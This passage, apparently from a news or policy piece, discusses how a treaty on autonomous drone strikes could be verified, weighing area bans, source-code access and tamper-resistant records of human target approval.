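A complete ban on drone strikes in a certain area would be the easiest to check, because investigators would not need to know who or what chose the target. It would also forbid attacks that people controlled throughout, so armies are unlikely to accept it.

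Türkiye has already said that nothing in the September text should require states to share source code or training data. If that view prevails, investigators would have to rely on captured weapons. Ukrainian experts could examine the software from Zaporizhzhia because the computer was unencrypted, but Russia or any other army could easily encrypt its computers.

A treaty could instead require armies to keep tamper-resistant records of who approved a target, when, and within what limits, and to give them to investigators after a suspected violation. These records need not reveal how the software recognises a tank. Failing to produce them would itself break the treaty, so investigators would not also have to prove what the drone's software had done. The rule would be least reliable for drones without a communications link, because the explosion would usually destroy any record of what they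 selected. Investigators could still ask for the limits that officers set before launch and check whether the drone struck within them.
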